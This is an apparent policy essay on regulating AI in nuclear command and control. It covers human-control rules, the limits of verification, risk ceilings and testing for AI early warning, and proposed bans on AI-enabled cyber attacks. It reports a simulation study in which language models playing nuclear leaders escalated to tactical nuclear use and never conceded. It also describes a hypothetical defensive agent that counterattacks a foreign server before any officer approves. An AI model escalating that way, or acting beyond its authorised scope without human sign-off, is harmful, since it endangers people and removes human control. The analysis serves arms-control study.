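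A serious argument for leaving Perimeter unchanged is that leaders who trust it can wait when a warning arrives, because they know retaliation will follow even if the warning is real and they die. Without it, they may feel they must fire before the missiles land. A rule that prohibited all delegation could therefore make a mistaken launch more likely. This argument seems right, and it is the main reason for the article to permit delegation to people. But it doesn't justify removing the officers, who are the only protection if an earthquake, an accident or a corrupted sensor produces the wrong readings.

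### An officer with minutes to decide

Suppose software in a warning centre reports a missile attack with 97 per cent confidence and recommends a response, and an officer has four minutes to confirm it. The officer confirms, the president accepts the recommendation, and two crew members turn their keys. This launch would comply with every paragraph of the article, even though nearly all the analysis behind it was done by software. Kimball warns of "automation bias", the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement.

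Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged the 1983 alarm to be false, told the BBC in an interview quoted by the Washington Examiner that no rule limited how long he could think before reporting a strike, though he knew that every second counted. He delayed his report and realised only 23 minutes later that nothing had happened. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between American and Russian territory. If an order took eight minutes to reach the crews and get their missiles out of the silos, the leader would have to decide within 22 minutes of the enemy's launch, and could not wait as long as Petrov did to be certain.

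Petrov also had no authority to launch anything. His reports informed a decision that others would make. The 2022 wording of the three Western allies would have covered his role, but the statement by Biden and Xi would not. If software had replaced him and sent the false alarm straight to Moscow, a Soviet leader could still have made a human decision based on five missiles that didn't exist.

A treaty could reduce this danger without measuring judgement. It could require that a launch never proceeds if the officer does nothing, and that nobody punishes an officer for declining to confirm one. Giving the officer more time would probably help more than either rule. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, and that change would give the officer hours instead of minutes to decide. Rules on the quality of the warning belong in a separate safety standard.

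### Why inspection is hardest here

To show that only a person can launch a missile, a state would have to reveal every path by which a launch order can travel. Inspectors would need to see how crews recognise a genuine order, which radio and backup links carry it, who may give it if the leader dies, and where those people would be. An enemy could use the same information to forge an order, jam the links or kill the deputies in the first minutes of a war.

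Mittelsteadt's method for drones doesn't solve this problem, because inspectors would still have to see the launcher and the path of the order to fire. Those are the less sensitive parts of a drone, but in nuclear command they are the parts a state protects most carefully. A leak about one type of drone might lead to the loss of some aircraft, whereas a leak about launch links could leave a country unable to retaliate at all. Fear of this makes automatic systems attractive, so inspection could increase the danger it was supposed to reduce.

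A state could also add an automatic launch mode in a crisis, when it would not welcome inspectors, so the rule badly fails Nitze's test of timely detection. Sealed records fail too, because although a treaty organisation can sample records of drone strikes, there are no nuclear strikes to sample.

### Substitutes for inspection

The least intrusive substitute is to exchange doctrine. The General Assembly asked nuclear powers to publish theirs and, where security allows, to tell relevant forums how they implement human control. Kimball proposes that they report regularly to a standing group of government experts. A published doctrine shows only what a government wants others to believe, but it is stronger evidence if the government trains its forces with the same document, because a false version would confuse its own officers. Talks about doctrine could also reveal disagreements over terms.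 Russian officials could say whether they regard Perimeter as human control, and American officials could explain which actions count as "critical to informing" the president.

Domestic law is public. If Congress banned AI from making launch decisions, foreign governments would know that American officials who built a system to make them were breaking the law, and that repeal would require a public vote. They would still not know whether a classified programme complied. A Russian or Chinese statute would be weaker evidence of what the country's leaders could do, because neither country's legislature or courts can easily constrain them. A law can also be stronger evidence of danger than of safety, as North Korea's is.

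In a demonstration, foreign officers might watch a crew at a training site receive a mock order, check it and turn two keys. A modest precedent dates from around New Year 2000, when Russian and American officers in Colorado watched missile-warning data together because both governments worried that the millennium computer bug would cause false alarms. A demonstration would show visitors that the human procedure exists and that a crew knows it, but not whether a second, automatic path bypasses the crew.

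States could also share data on exercises, such as how long each step took and how often officers asked for more evidence or refused. People's response times vary, so a range of two to eleven minutes across fifty exercises would mean people were probably involved, while a reply of exactly four seconds every time would mean they probably weren't. Rivals can check some of this data by listening to military communications. Exercises would also show that commanders expect people to make the decision in a war, since armed forces usually fight as they train. This reassurance is weakest for software, because a crew must practise a procedure to be good at it, but an automatic launch mode can stay switched off in every exercise and still work.

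None of the four measures can prove that no automatic launch path exists. Together they could make a false claim harder to maintain, because the doctrine, the law, the crews' habits and the exercise records would all have to be consistent with it. They would also show each government how the others understand human control. That may be the greater benefit, since a misunderstanding about Perimeter could matter in a crisis even if nobody is lying.

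### Whether an uncheckable promise is worth having

Sceptics can point out that governments give up nothing by making this promise. Governments have made it because they had no plans to let a machine launch their missiles, and it leaves them free to use AI for nearly everything that comes before the decision. The State Department's declaration lost its nuclear paragraph within the year, without legal consequence. Making the promise binding would not necessarily help. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no verification system, and then ran a vast secret biological weapons programme.

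Soviet cheating on the biological weapons ban is limited evidence that states would break this rule. Soviet leaders thought they would gain from cheating, whereas few leaders would want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them. A government that wants to follow the rule for its own safety does not need inspectors to make it comply. The promise can also survive a change of leadership. The Trump administration repeated the commitment to a human in the loop in 2026, although it voted against the UN resolution and was pressing its forces to adopt AI faster.

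A rule also has effects inside a government. An engineer designing a new command system could cite it when a superior asked for an automatic option, and a legislature could ask whether the design complied. RSIS argues that the nuclear powers' opposition to a non-binding resolution suggests they expect such texts to create norms and wanted to guard against that. But they may just have disliked the wording.

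The one important exception to the argument from self-interest is a government that expects a first strike to kill everyone who could order a reply, and so may want an automatic system. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret for years, even though a secret system deters nobody, perhaps because it was meant more to reassure Soviet leaders than to frighten American ones. Rivals therefore can't count on a government to reveal a violation by advertising its system as a deterrent. A promise to require a human decision is least reliable when a government fears such a strike, which is also when the promise matters most.

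A narrow treaty article looks worth having, mainly because it would require little of states and would settle what the words mean, but it should not make anyone complacent. Kimball notes that AI could make the exception more common by helping states find the missiles and submarines that their rivals rely on for retaliation. Reducing the fear of losing those forces may do more to keep people in charge than a better definition of human control. Among other steps, Kimball proposes a freeze on launchers for long-range nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800, and China has an estimated 550, counting silos that are still empty. Satellites can count silos, so a freeze would be far easier to verify than what happens inside a command bunker.

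## A safety standard for AI in nuclear warning and planning

Several researchers have proposed safety standards for the software that spots missiles, sorts intelligence and draws up options for whoever decides on a nuclear launch. A rule that a person must make that decision does not improve the software.

Outsiders disagree about how much nuclear forces already use AI. The retired American general Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command system, but thought its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* (2025) reports that American early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability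 in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority, though work continues on protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI tools into nuclear command. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI, which can mean a few hand-written rules or a large neural network.

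### Which uses to permit

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, offers six conditions that make a use of AI less risky: mistakes have minor consequences, companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, someone can check the output against the facts, the rest of the system works without the AI, and a safeguard limits the damage if the AI fails. A use makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets.

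Maintenance meets most of them. Software that predicts which missile parts are about to fail will sometimes be wrong and a spare part will be wasted, but engineers can check its record. Shanahan also expects AI to be valuable in warhead design and weapon safety, with minimal risk. The Federation's memo also describes this work as safer than warning or decision support, but notes that a poorly secured model could leak technical data about the weapons. Lin would also let software flag warning signs about people with access to nuclear weapons, for a human to review.

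Communications have received less attention. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), Saltini and Pan of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies count improving communication efficiency among the low-stakes uses. The stakes rise if the software can block a message. A program that wrongly classified a radio link as compromised and shut it down might cut off a crew waiting for an order to stand down. Lin's condition that everything else must work without the AI matters most here.

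Lin and Kimball disagree about the use of AI in attack planning. Lin is fairly comfortable with software that works out a cruise missile's route or proposes targets before a conflict, because officers have time to examine the result. Lin sees more risk in software that chooses targets in real time or recommends a course of action. Kimball would keep AI-assisted software out of nuclear target selection altogether. Lin's distinction would be easier for armed forces to accept, but an error in a peacetime plan can go unnoticed for years and emerge in a crisis, when nobody has time to recheck the plan. A standard could require planners to rework a sample of each plan without the software.

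Shanahan is strictest about intelligence analysis, and in September 2025 considered large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved since, which weakens the complaint about brittleness. Shanahan's other concern, that AI's influence can go unnoticed, applies however good the models are. An analyst with no nuclear duties might use a chatbot to summarise some reports, a colleague might build the summary into a broader assessment, and a president might read the result without knowing that AI had shaped it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and would accept prohibitions where studies show that the combined effects are bad enough. Disclosure takes little effort, but if most documents have passed through such a tool,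 readers will learn very little from a label unless it states what the tool did.

The wording of the output matters too. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), by Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, describes an algorithm that recognises a missile being fuelled. An analyst who sees the label "fueling" may look for more evidence, whereas the label "preparing to launch" already includes a conclusion that the analyst should have drawn.

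Early warning divides the authors most:

- Saltini, in a 2023 commentary for the European Leadership Network, called for a moratorium on neural networks in critical nuclear command systems until engineers can explain how they reach their results. Older rule-based programs could stay.
- Depp and Scharre think AI could lower nuclear risk by improving detection. American practice already requires two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm an attack. They ask whether it should also require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data.
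- Lin is wary of letting AI combine all the sensor data and judge whether an attack is under way. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. The tape imitated the data from a real attack, so Lin thinks an AI that saw only sensor data would almost certainly have believed it.

Governments with the least time to decide would be the hardest to persuade to accept a moratorium. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) recall in the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. No person can do much analysis in that time, so Pakistan has a strong incentive to automate it, but it would have almost no time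 to correct the software's mistakes.

### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan would regulate the result instead of listing permitted uses. They want states to agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then to quantify that goal. They suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. This limit would apply to each state's whole command system, including the parts that don't use AI.

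The method comes from nuclear power regulation. American regulators used to prescribe safety features without working out how likely any particular accident was. A 1975 study began to estimate those odds, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 made that work more urgent. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in 1,000,000 years of a reactor's operation. This approach gives the operator more freedom in how to meet the benchmark. The commission gives the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device.

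This approach suits AI in some ways. States will use different systems, and those systems will change, so a list of approved features would soon be out of date. Saltini and Pan also argue that promising to keep a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, because nobody has shown how much it lowers the risk.

Analysts estimate the risk by drawing an event tree. They start with something going wrong, list the safeguards that might stop it, and multiply the chances that each one fails. Saltini and Pan describe a tree that begins with an AI system reporting a threat that doesn't exist. They give no probabilities for it, so the figures below are illustrative.

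| Step | Officer checks the data | Officer tends to trust the software |
|---|---|---|
| Software reports an attack that isn't happening | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 100 a year |
| Backup system fails to correct it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Officer fails to catch it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Leader orders a launch | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Accidental launch | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 200,000 a year |

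With the same software, the risk is right at the ceiling if the officer is careful and fifty times the ceiling if the officer is trusting. This is also only one of many ways the system could go wrong, and analysts would have to add their risks together.

Saltini and Pan give 1 in 10,000,000 as an example, without deriving it. It is ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark, but a nuclear war could do far more than ten times the damage of a reactor accident. If all nine nuclear-armed states were exactly at the ceiling for a century, the total risk would be about 1 in 11,000. The ceiling also covers only false alarms. A state could meet it by switching off its warning system, though no government that fears a surprise attack would do so. Designers can usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but the system will miss more real attacks, so a workable standard would need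 limits on both false alarms and missed attacks.

### Why most alarms would be false

A warning system can be extremely accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds the alarm, because real attacks are so rare.

Suppose the software assesses 10,000 events a year, such as space launches, fires and strange reflections, and mistakes one in a million of them for an attack. That produces 0.01 false alarms a year, or one a century. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 0.1 per cent a year and the software would detect 99 per cent of attacks. That produces 0.00099 true alarms a year. The share of alarms that are real is then:

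0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.01) ≈ 9 per cent

About ten in eleven alarms would be false. An officer who knew only that the software correctly classified 999,999 of every million harmless events might assume that most alarms were real.

Nobody knows the true chance of an attack, and it changes. If a severe crisis raised it to 10 per cent a year, about ten alarms in eleven would be real, even though the software and the message on the screen were the same. The rest would be false, and a mistake would be most dangerous during such a crisis. How far the officer should believe an alarm therefore depends on the political situation, which the sensors can't measure.

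A second sensor helps a great deal. In the quiet year, if a separate radar wrongly confirms one false alarm in a hundred and correctly confirms 99 per cent of real attacks, the share of confirmed alarms that are real rises from 9 to about 91 per cent. This calculation assumes that the two systems fail for unrelated reasons. If engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks, the same odd event might fool both, and the second confirmation would be worth little. Depp and Scharre propose separate algorithms and separate training data to address this problem.

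### What testing can prove

If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent, or roughly 3 ÷ *p* trials. For a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, that means about 30 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47 million in total.

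Saltini and Pan's ceiling is yearly, so each trial of the whole system would have to represent a year of operation. The historical record is far too short to provide enough trials. By the same formula, eighty years without an accidental launch show only that the yearly risk is probably below about 4 per cent.

Event trees reduce the amount of testing needed. Showing that a backup fails no more than once in a hundred times takes about 300 trials without a failure, which is practical. Showing that software mistakes no more than one harmless event in a million for an attack takes three million. Engineers could run these trials by operating the new software alongside the existing system, without letting it alert anyone, but at 10,000 events a year this would take 300 years.

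They would therefore have to rely on simulated data for both training and testing. Su and colleagues note that there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from, and Saltini regards the dependence on synthetic data as one of the main reasons for a moratorium. A computer can generate 30 million attacks and non-attacks in a reasonable time, but they are not independent trials if they all come from one simulator. If the simulator's programmers had never thought of sunlight reflecting off clouds, which caused a false alarm in 1983, the software could pass every run and still fail when it happened in reality. More runs would make the testers more confident without revealing the flaw.

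Simulation can still find faults, and testers can include each false alarm from history, but it can't justify a figure like 1 in 10 million. Saltini and Pan acknowledge much of this. They note that the method struggles with human error and safety culture, and that countries may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or too high even at its lowest. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

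Lin sets conditions instead, and doesn't believe that anyone can reduce them to a single measure. Lin seems closer to the truth for a treaty, because a government could always produce an event tree with a result just under the ceiling, and no other government could prove it wrong. The number is more useful to designers, because the tree shows which safeguard is weakest and how much improving it would help. Civil regulators have kept some fixed requirements alongside their numbers, including layers of backup that are unlikely to fail together, and a standard for nuclear warning should probably do the same.

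### Officers who trust the software

The officer's line in the table is the hardest to fill in because, although automation bias is well known from accidents, accidents don't show how often people defer to a machine that happens to be right.

Depp and Scharre cite the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, including the British Tornado mentioned earlier. People were in the loop both times but didn't fully understand the system they were supposed to control. Depp and Scharre also cite the Air France crash of 2009 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which are less clearly cases of too much trust. The Air France autopilot disconnected and the crew misread what the aircraft was doing, while the 737 MAX pilots struggled against software that kept pushing the nose down. In all three crashes, people had to take over suddenly from automation they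 had not been following closely. Depp and Scharre think it unrealistic to expect anyone to watch a machine for hours and then spot its one mistake, and an officer waiting for an alarm that comes once a century has much the same job.

People can also trust a machine too little. Saltini and Pan note that an operator who dismisses the software may hesitate when speed matters. Stanislav Petrov had specific reasons to doubt the alarm in 1983: the system showed suspiciously few missiles, and ground radars had not picked them up. He could check the alarm against the radar data because that data came from a separate source. Lin describes the opposite arrangement, in which an automated chain turns sensor data into a confident recommendation and the leader, though still in the loop, has no other information that could justify disagreeing.

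A standard can address this without measuring anyone's state of mind. It could require the display to show the underlying data, separate what the sensors detected from what the software concluded, and give the share of past alarms that were real. The Federation's memo proposes testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Testers could insert false alarms into ordinary shifts and count how many the officers catch. About 300 such tests without a miss would support the 1-in-100 figure in the table, provided the officers couldn't tell they were being tested and nobody further up the chain could act on the alarm.

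### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Software that recommends a course of action raises a different question, which is what advice it would give. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in two-player games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

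At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Threats to use them rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

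GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline, and lost every such game against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Testing it only in open-ended crises would therefore have made it seem cautious.

These results don't show that AI in a command system would start a nuclear war. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that the models' opportunity might not come again. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and newer models may behave differently. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the study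 can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. Payne had no human players for comparison, but cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Playing a president is also very different from working in a warning centre. A program that classifies infrared flashes has no opponent to outbid, and Payne observes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The study is most relevant to decision support, where software that never suggests a concession could narrow a leader's choices without anyone noticing. It gives good reason to test such software under deadlines, from both sides of a conflict and in losing positions, and to require it to offer ways to back down.

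### How to check a standard without seeing the data

Lin doubts that anyone could verify an international limit on AI in nuclear command, even with intrusive inspections, but has more confidence in steps governments take for their own safety. It therefore makes sense to start with national certification.

The Federation's memo sets out an American version. Several bodies, including Strategic Command (which runs the country's nuclear forces) and the agency responsible for the warheads, would write a common framework for assessing risk. It would include tests of how often AI systems invent information, how operators respond to them and how well the systems withstand simulated hacking. The Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply the framework with Strategic Command.

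The weak point is that Strategic Command would help certify the systems it wants to use. In civil nuclear power, the regulator is separate from the company that runs the reactor. A nuclear-armed state could similarly assign certification to an office outside the chain of command, with the right clearances and the power to refuse approval. A certificate should lapse when engineers retrain the model or change the sensors, since the old test results would no longer apply. Su and colleagues suggest sorting systems by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does, so that the strictest tests would apply to warning and decision support rather than maintenance schedules.

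States could go further by agreeing on how to test. Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states share safety practices and develop common standards for safety and performance. They see a precedent in past cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. A government can explain how such a lock works without revealing the code. Similarly, experts from several countries could write test cases based on the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, and try them on a demonstration system that no military uses. Each state would add its own secret cases, because developers could train their software to pass the published ones.

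Peer review would let foreign experts examine how a state tests its systems without seeing the systems. They might look at the test plan, the number of trials, the rules for retesting after an update, and who can reject a system. They could ask whether the two algorithms that confirm an alarm were trained on separate data, and how often systems have been rejected. They wouldn't see the sensor data, the alarm thresholds or the detailed results, any of which could help an enemy attack unnoticed or trigger a false alarm.

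A state could still show visitors a careful process and operate a different system. It would gain less from this than from hiding missiles, because a faulty warning system endangers its owner as well. Nitze's test also fits badly here, because a hidden fault brings no military benefit for the other side to deny. The more likely problem is a government that wants faster warnings so badly that it skips the tests. Reviewers might be able to detect this from the dates, since a system that entered service three months after its designers finished it can't have run alongside the old one for a year.

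## A ban on AI-enabled cyber attacks on nuclear command and essential services

A well-tested warning system can still mislead the officers who use it if an enemy has broken into it. A cyber attack can be harder to notice than the bombing of a radar station because, as Acton (2020) explains in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, the loss of data may look like a malfunction, and the attacker can also feed false data to decision-makers. According to *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, most scholars of the subject consider such weaknesses in nuclear command the most dangerous consequence of the digital revolution, and most also think these weaknesses give governments more reason to strike first.

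AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little or no supervision, could make these attacks more common. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that agents able to run cyber operations on their own will intensify competition between states, because attacks will need less labour.

Some proposed bans cover nuclear command, some cover essential services such as electricity, water and hospitals, and some cover both. The two categories overlap because warning centres need electricity. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), a joint paper by American and Chinese experts, counts power supplies as part of nuclear command.

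### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law also governs cyber operations during armed conflict, so an attack on a hospital is unlawful whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. Governments disagree about whether shutting down a computer without physically damaging it counts as an attack. A nuclear command centre is a military target, so humanitarian law does little to protect it. In peacetime the UN Charter forbids the use of force, but most cyber operations do too little damage to count as force.

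In 2015, a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on eleven norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or disrupts its services to the public. They should also protect their own infrastructure, help states whose infrastructure is under attack, and not knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. The norms are political commitments and do not mention AI. They also apply poorly to nuclear command, which provides no service to the public.

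A UN working group continued these discussions until July 2025. Its final report calls the norms voluntary and non-binding, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The report also mentions the need to keep AI systems and their training data safe and secure, which would protect AI but not restrain its use in attacks.

The General Assembly then endorsed a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the first meetings of the Mechanism's expert groups for 7–11 December. The working group had no mandate to deal with AI, but EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* predicts that the new forum will take it up, partly because its first chair also co-chairs the UN's dialogue on AI governance.

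Like the CCW, the forum makes decisions by consensus. Its members continue a long-standing disagreement about whether states need binding obligations or should carry out the norms they already have. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the July session. Russia sees no need, however, for new prohibitions on autonomous weapons. EU Cyber Direct considers a treaty unlikely in the near term and hopes instead that the forum will make its directory of national contacts useful in crises.

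### Three ways to write a ban

| Ban | Possible wording | What an accuser would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| By target | No cyber operations against another party's nuclear command, with or without AI | Who broke in |
| By means | No AI system may start a cyber attack on nuclear command or essential services without a human order | Who attacked, and that nobody gave the order |
| By effect | No cyber operation may cut off electricity, water or hospital care to more than 10,000 people | Who caused the failure, and how many people it affected |

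Acton suggests a ban defined by target, under which states would agree not to launch cyber operations of any kind, including espionage, against each other's nuclear forces and command systems.

The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, defines what it would prohibit by both target and means. It followed three years of meetings between experts from the five recognised nuclear powers. Parties would promise, in a political declaration, not to develop, deploy or use AI "with the intent to cause harm, disruption, or unauthorized access" to each other's nuclear capabilities. The framework lists "no cyberattacks" on nuclear command or crisis communication channels under that promise. It is unclear whether an attack by human hackers without AI would break it. Protecting the crisis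 channels is sensible, since rivals would need them to explain an accident.

In September 2026, two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts proposed limits on how AI may be used in cyber attacks. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a red line against AI that attacks nuclear command autonomously, along with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants both countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. Sisson's rule would still allow a person to order an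 attack on nuclear command, which could frighten the target as much as an attack started by AI.

A ban defined by an attack's effects would make the UN norm on critical infrastructure binding above a set threshold. The table's threshold of 10,000 people is only an illustration. This approach fits an argument in War on the Rocks that cyber arms control has to regulate behaviour because nobody can count cyber weapons. The article's model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other without limiting their numbers.

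Washington and Beijing discussed the subject in 2026 but agreed to none of these bans. The United States reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyber attacks at the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi (Stan, 2026, *What the US-China AI talks are really about*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). However, the United States announced a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents in its account of the meeting. Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these are confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they restrict nothing and include no verification or enforcement.

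In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in the loop on major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement comes closest to a ban by means, but nobody outside the two governments knows whether they consider a cyber attack a major military decision.

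### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

Suppose American engineers find foreign software in the network that connects a warning radar to its command centre. The software is copying data and has damaged nothing.

Acton's ban would prohibit intrusions for espionage as well as for attack, so the victim would not have to guess which the intruder intended. Another reason to include espionage is that someone could use the same weakness in the network to attack, even if the intruder's software can only spy.

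A ban would require governments to give up valuable intelligence. Acton notes that no practical group of high-resolution satellites in low orbit can watch one place continuously, whereas an intruder in a rival's command network might be able to track its forces all the time. Such tracking can be reassuring if it shows that the rival is not preparing to launch, but it can also reveal where mobile missiles are, which would help an enemy destroy them.

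Chinese participants in the joint study generally welcomed a promise not to intrude, but most American experts considered it inadvisable or impractical. Acton observes that the United States is more confident than China that its own nuclear weapons would survive an attack. The United States may therefore think it has less to gain from the promise and more intelligence to lose.

The other two bans would permit the intrusion, because a ban by means covers only attacks and a ban by effect applies only once a service has failed.

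Perkovich and colleagues describe three ways to define the protected systems without revealing too much:

- The parties could agree on a general description of core nuclear command systems.
- Each could give the other a list of some of its own systems.
- Each could keep its systems secret but notify the other when it finds an intrusion into one of them, and the intruder would then withdraw.

A list would tell an enemy where to look, and a general description would leave room for argument. Notification avoids both problems, but it would confirm to the intruder that it had found something important and that the victim had noticed. A government might prefer to watch the intruder quietly or feed it false information. Notification would still be the most useful of the three in a crisis, because continued intrusion after a warning would be much harder to excuse as a mistake.

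### One network for nuclear and conventional forces

A ban defined by target works best if nuclear command has separate networks, but it often does not. The United States uses some of the same communication and early-warning systems for both nuclear and conventional operations. China and Russia may too, though Acton finds them less open about it.

Acton (2018) gives the example of Russian early-warning radars, which also track objects in space. In a conventional war, the United States might attack them to protect its satellites from Russian weapons. Russia could interpret the attack as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. The United States has said it might respond with nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear attack on its own nuclear command systems.

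If the ban covers networks that carry both nuclear and conventional messages, each side has to leave some of its enemy's conventional communications alone in wartime. An army could also abuse the rule by routing a few nuclear messages through every network it wanted to protect. If the ban excludes these shared networks, it leaves out the systems that armed forces have most reason to attack and whose owners are most likely to misunderstand an attack.

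Even an attacker that tries to avoid nuclear command may reach it by accident. Hostile software can spread beyond its target, and Acton warns that physically separating networks is not a complete solution. Cyber weapons are also hard to test beforehand, because each one usually has to fit a particular network, and the attacker may know too little about that network.

Acton suggests a more modest rule, as do Perkovich and colleagues. A country's most senior leaders would have to approve cyber operations against nuclear command. Acton would extend this rule to shared networks, and wants planners to offer the leader at least one alternative that avoids nuclear command. This is a standard rather than a ban, and it would not protect the radar, but the person approving the attack would also be responsible for handling a nuclear crisis if it went wrong.

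### A defensive agent that strikes back

Suppose an AI agent guarding a Chinese military network detects an intrusion, traces it to an American server and disables the server before any officer sees the alert. If the server carried warning data, Washington might conclude that Beijing had attacked US nuclear command. Jiang worries about exchanges like this, in which each side treats the other's automatic response as a new attack.

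Under a ban defined by target, China would have broken the rule even though the intruder started the exchange. If the ban were defined by effect, whether China broke it would depend on what stopped working when the server failed, which the agent may not have known. An intruder might have routed the operation through a hospital's computers to hide its origin.

A ban by means depends on what counts as a human order. If it is enough that an officer switched the agent on six months earlier with permission to respond to intruders, the ban would allow almost any automatic counterattack. A better rule would let the agent block traffic, disconnect machines and make repairs on its own network, but require a person's approval each time before it interferes with anyone else's network. Defenders would lose some speed, though disconnecting the affected machines might stop the immediate damage.

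Investigators could check this rule slightly more easily than a general requirement of human control, because the victim could measure how quickly the counterattack came. If it came within half a second, a person almost certainly did not approve it. A longer delay would be weak evidence that someone did, since a programmer could add one.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications and to set up the channel for AI incidents. A hotline is only useful if someone answers, however, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom AsiaOne cites, points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during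 the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. She says Chinese officers would wait for a decision from the top leadership, which could take days.

### Why inspections would not help

Cyber weapons are as easy to copy and hide as other software, so inspectors could not usefully count them. Companies that test a bank's defences use the same tools as people who want to rob it, so finding the tools at a military base would not prove that anyone planned an attack. A government that showed its best cyber weapons to a rival would make them useless against that rival, which would fix the weaknesses they exploit.

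Acton accepts that a ban on operations against nuclear command would not be "verifiable in the traditional sense" but thinks it might still be enforceable. Each country would watch its own networks, so no foreign inspector would need to enter a command centre. A government considering a break-in would have to weigh the risk that the victim might notice and respond in kind.

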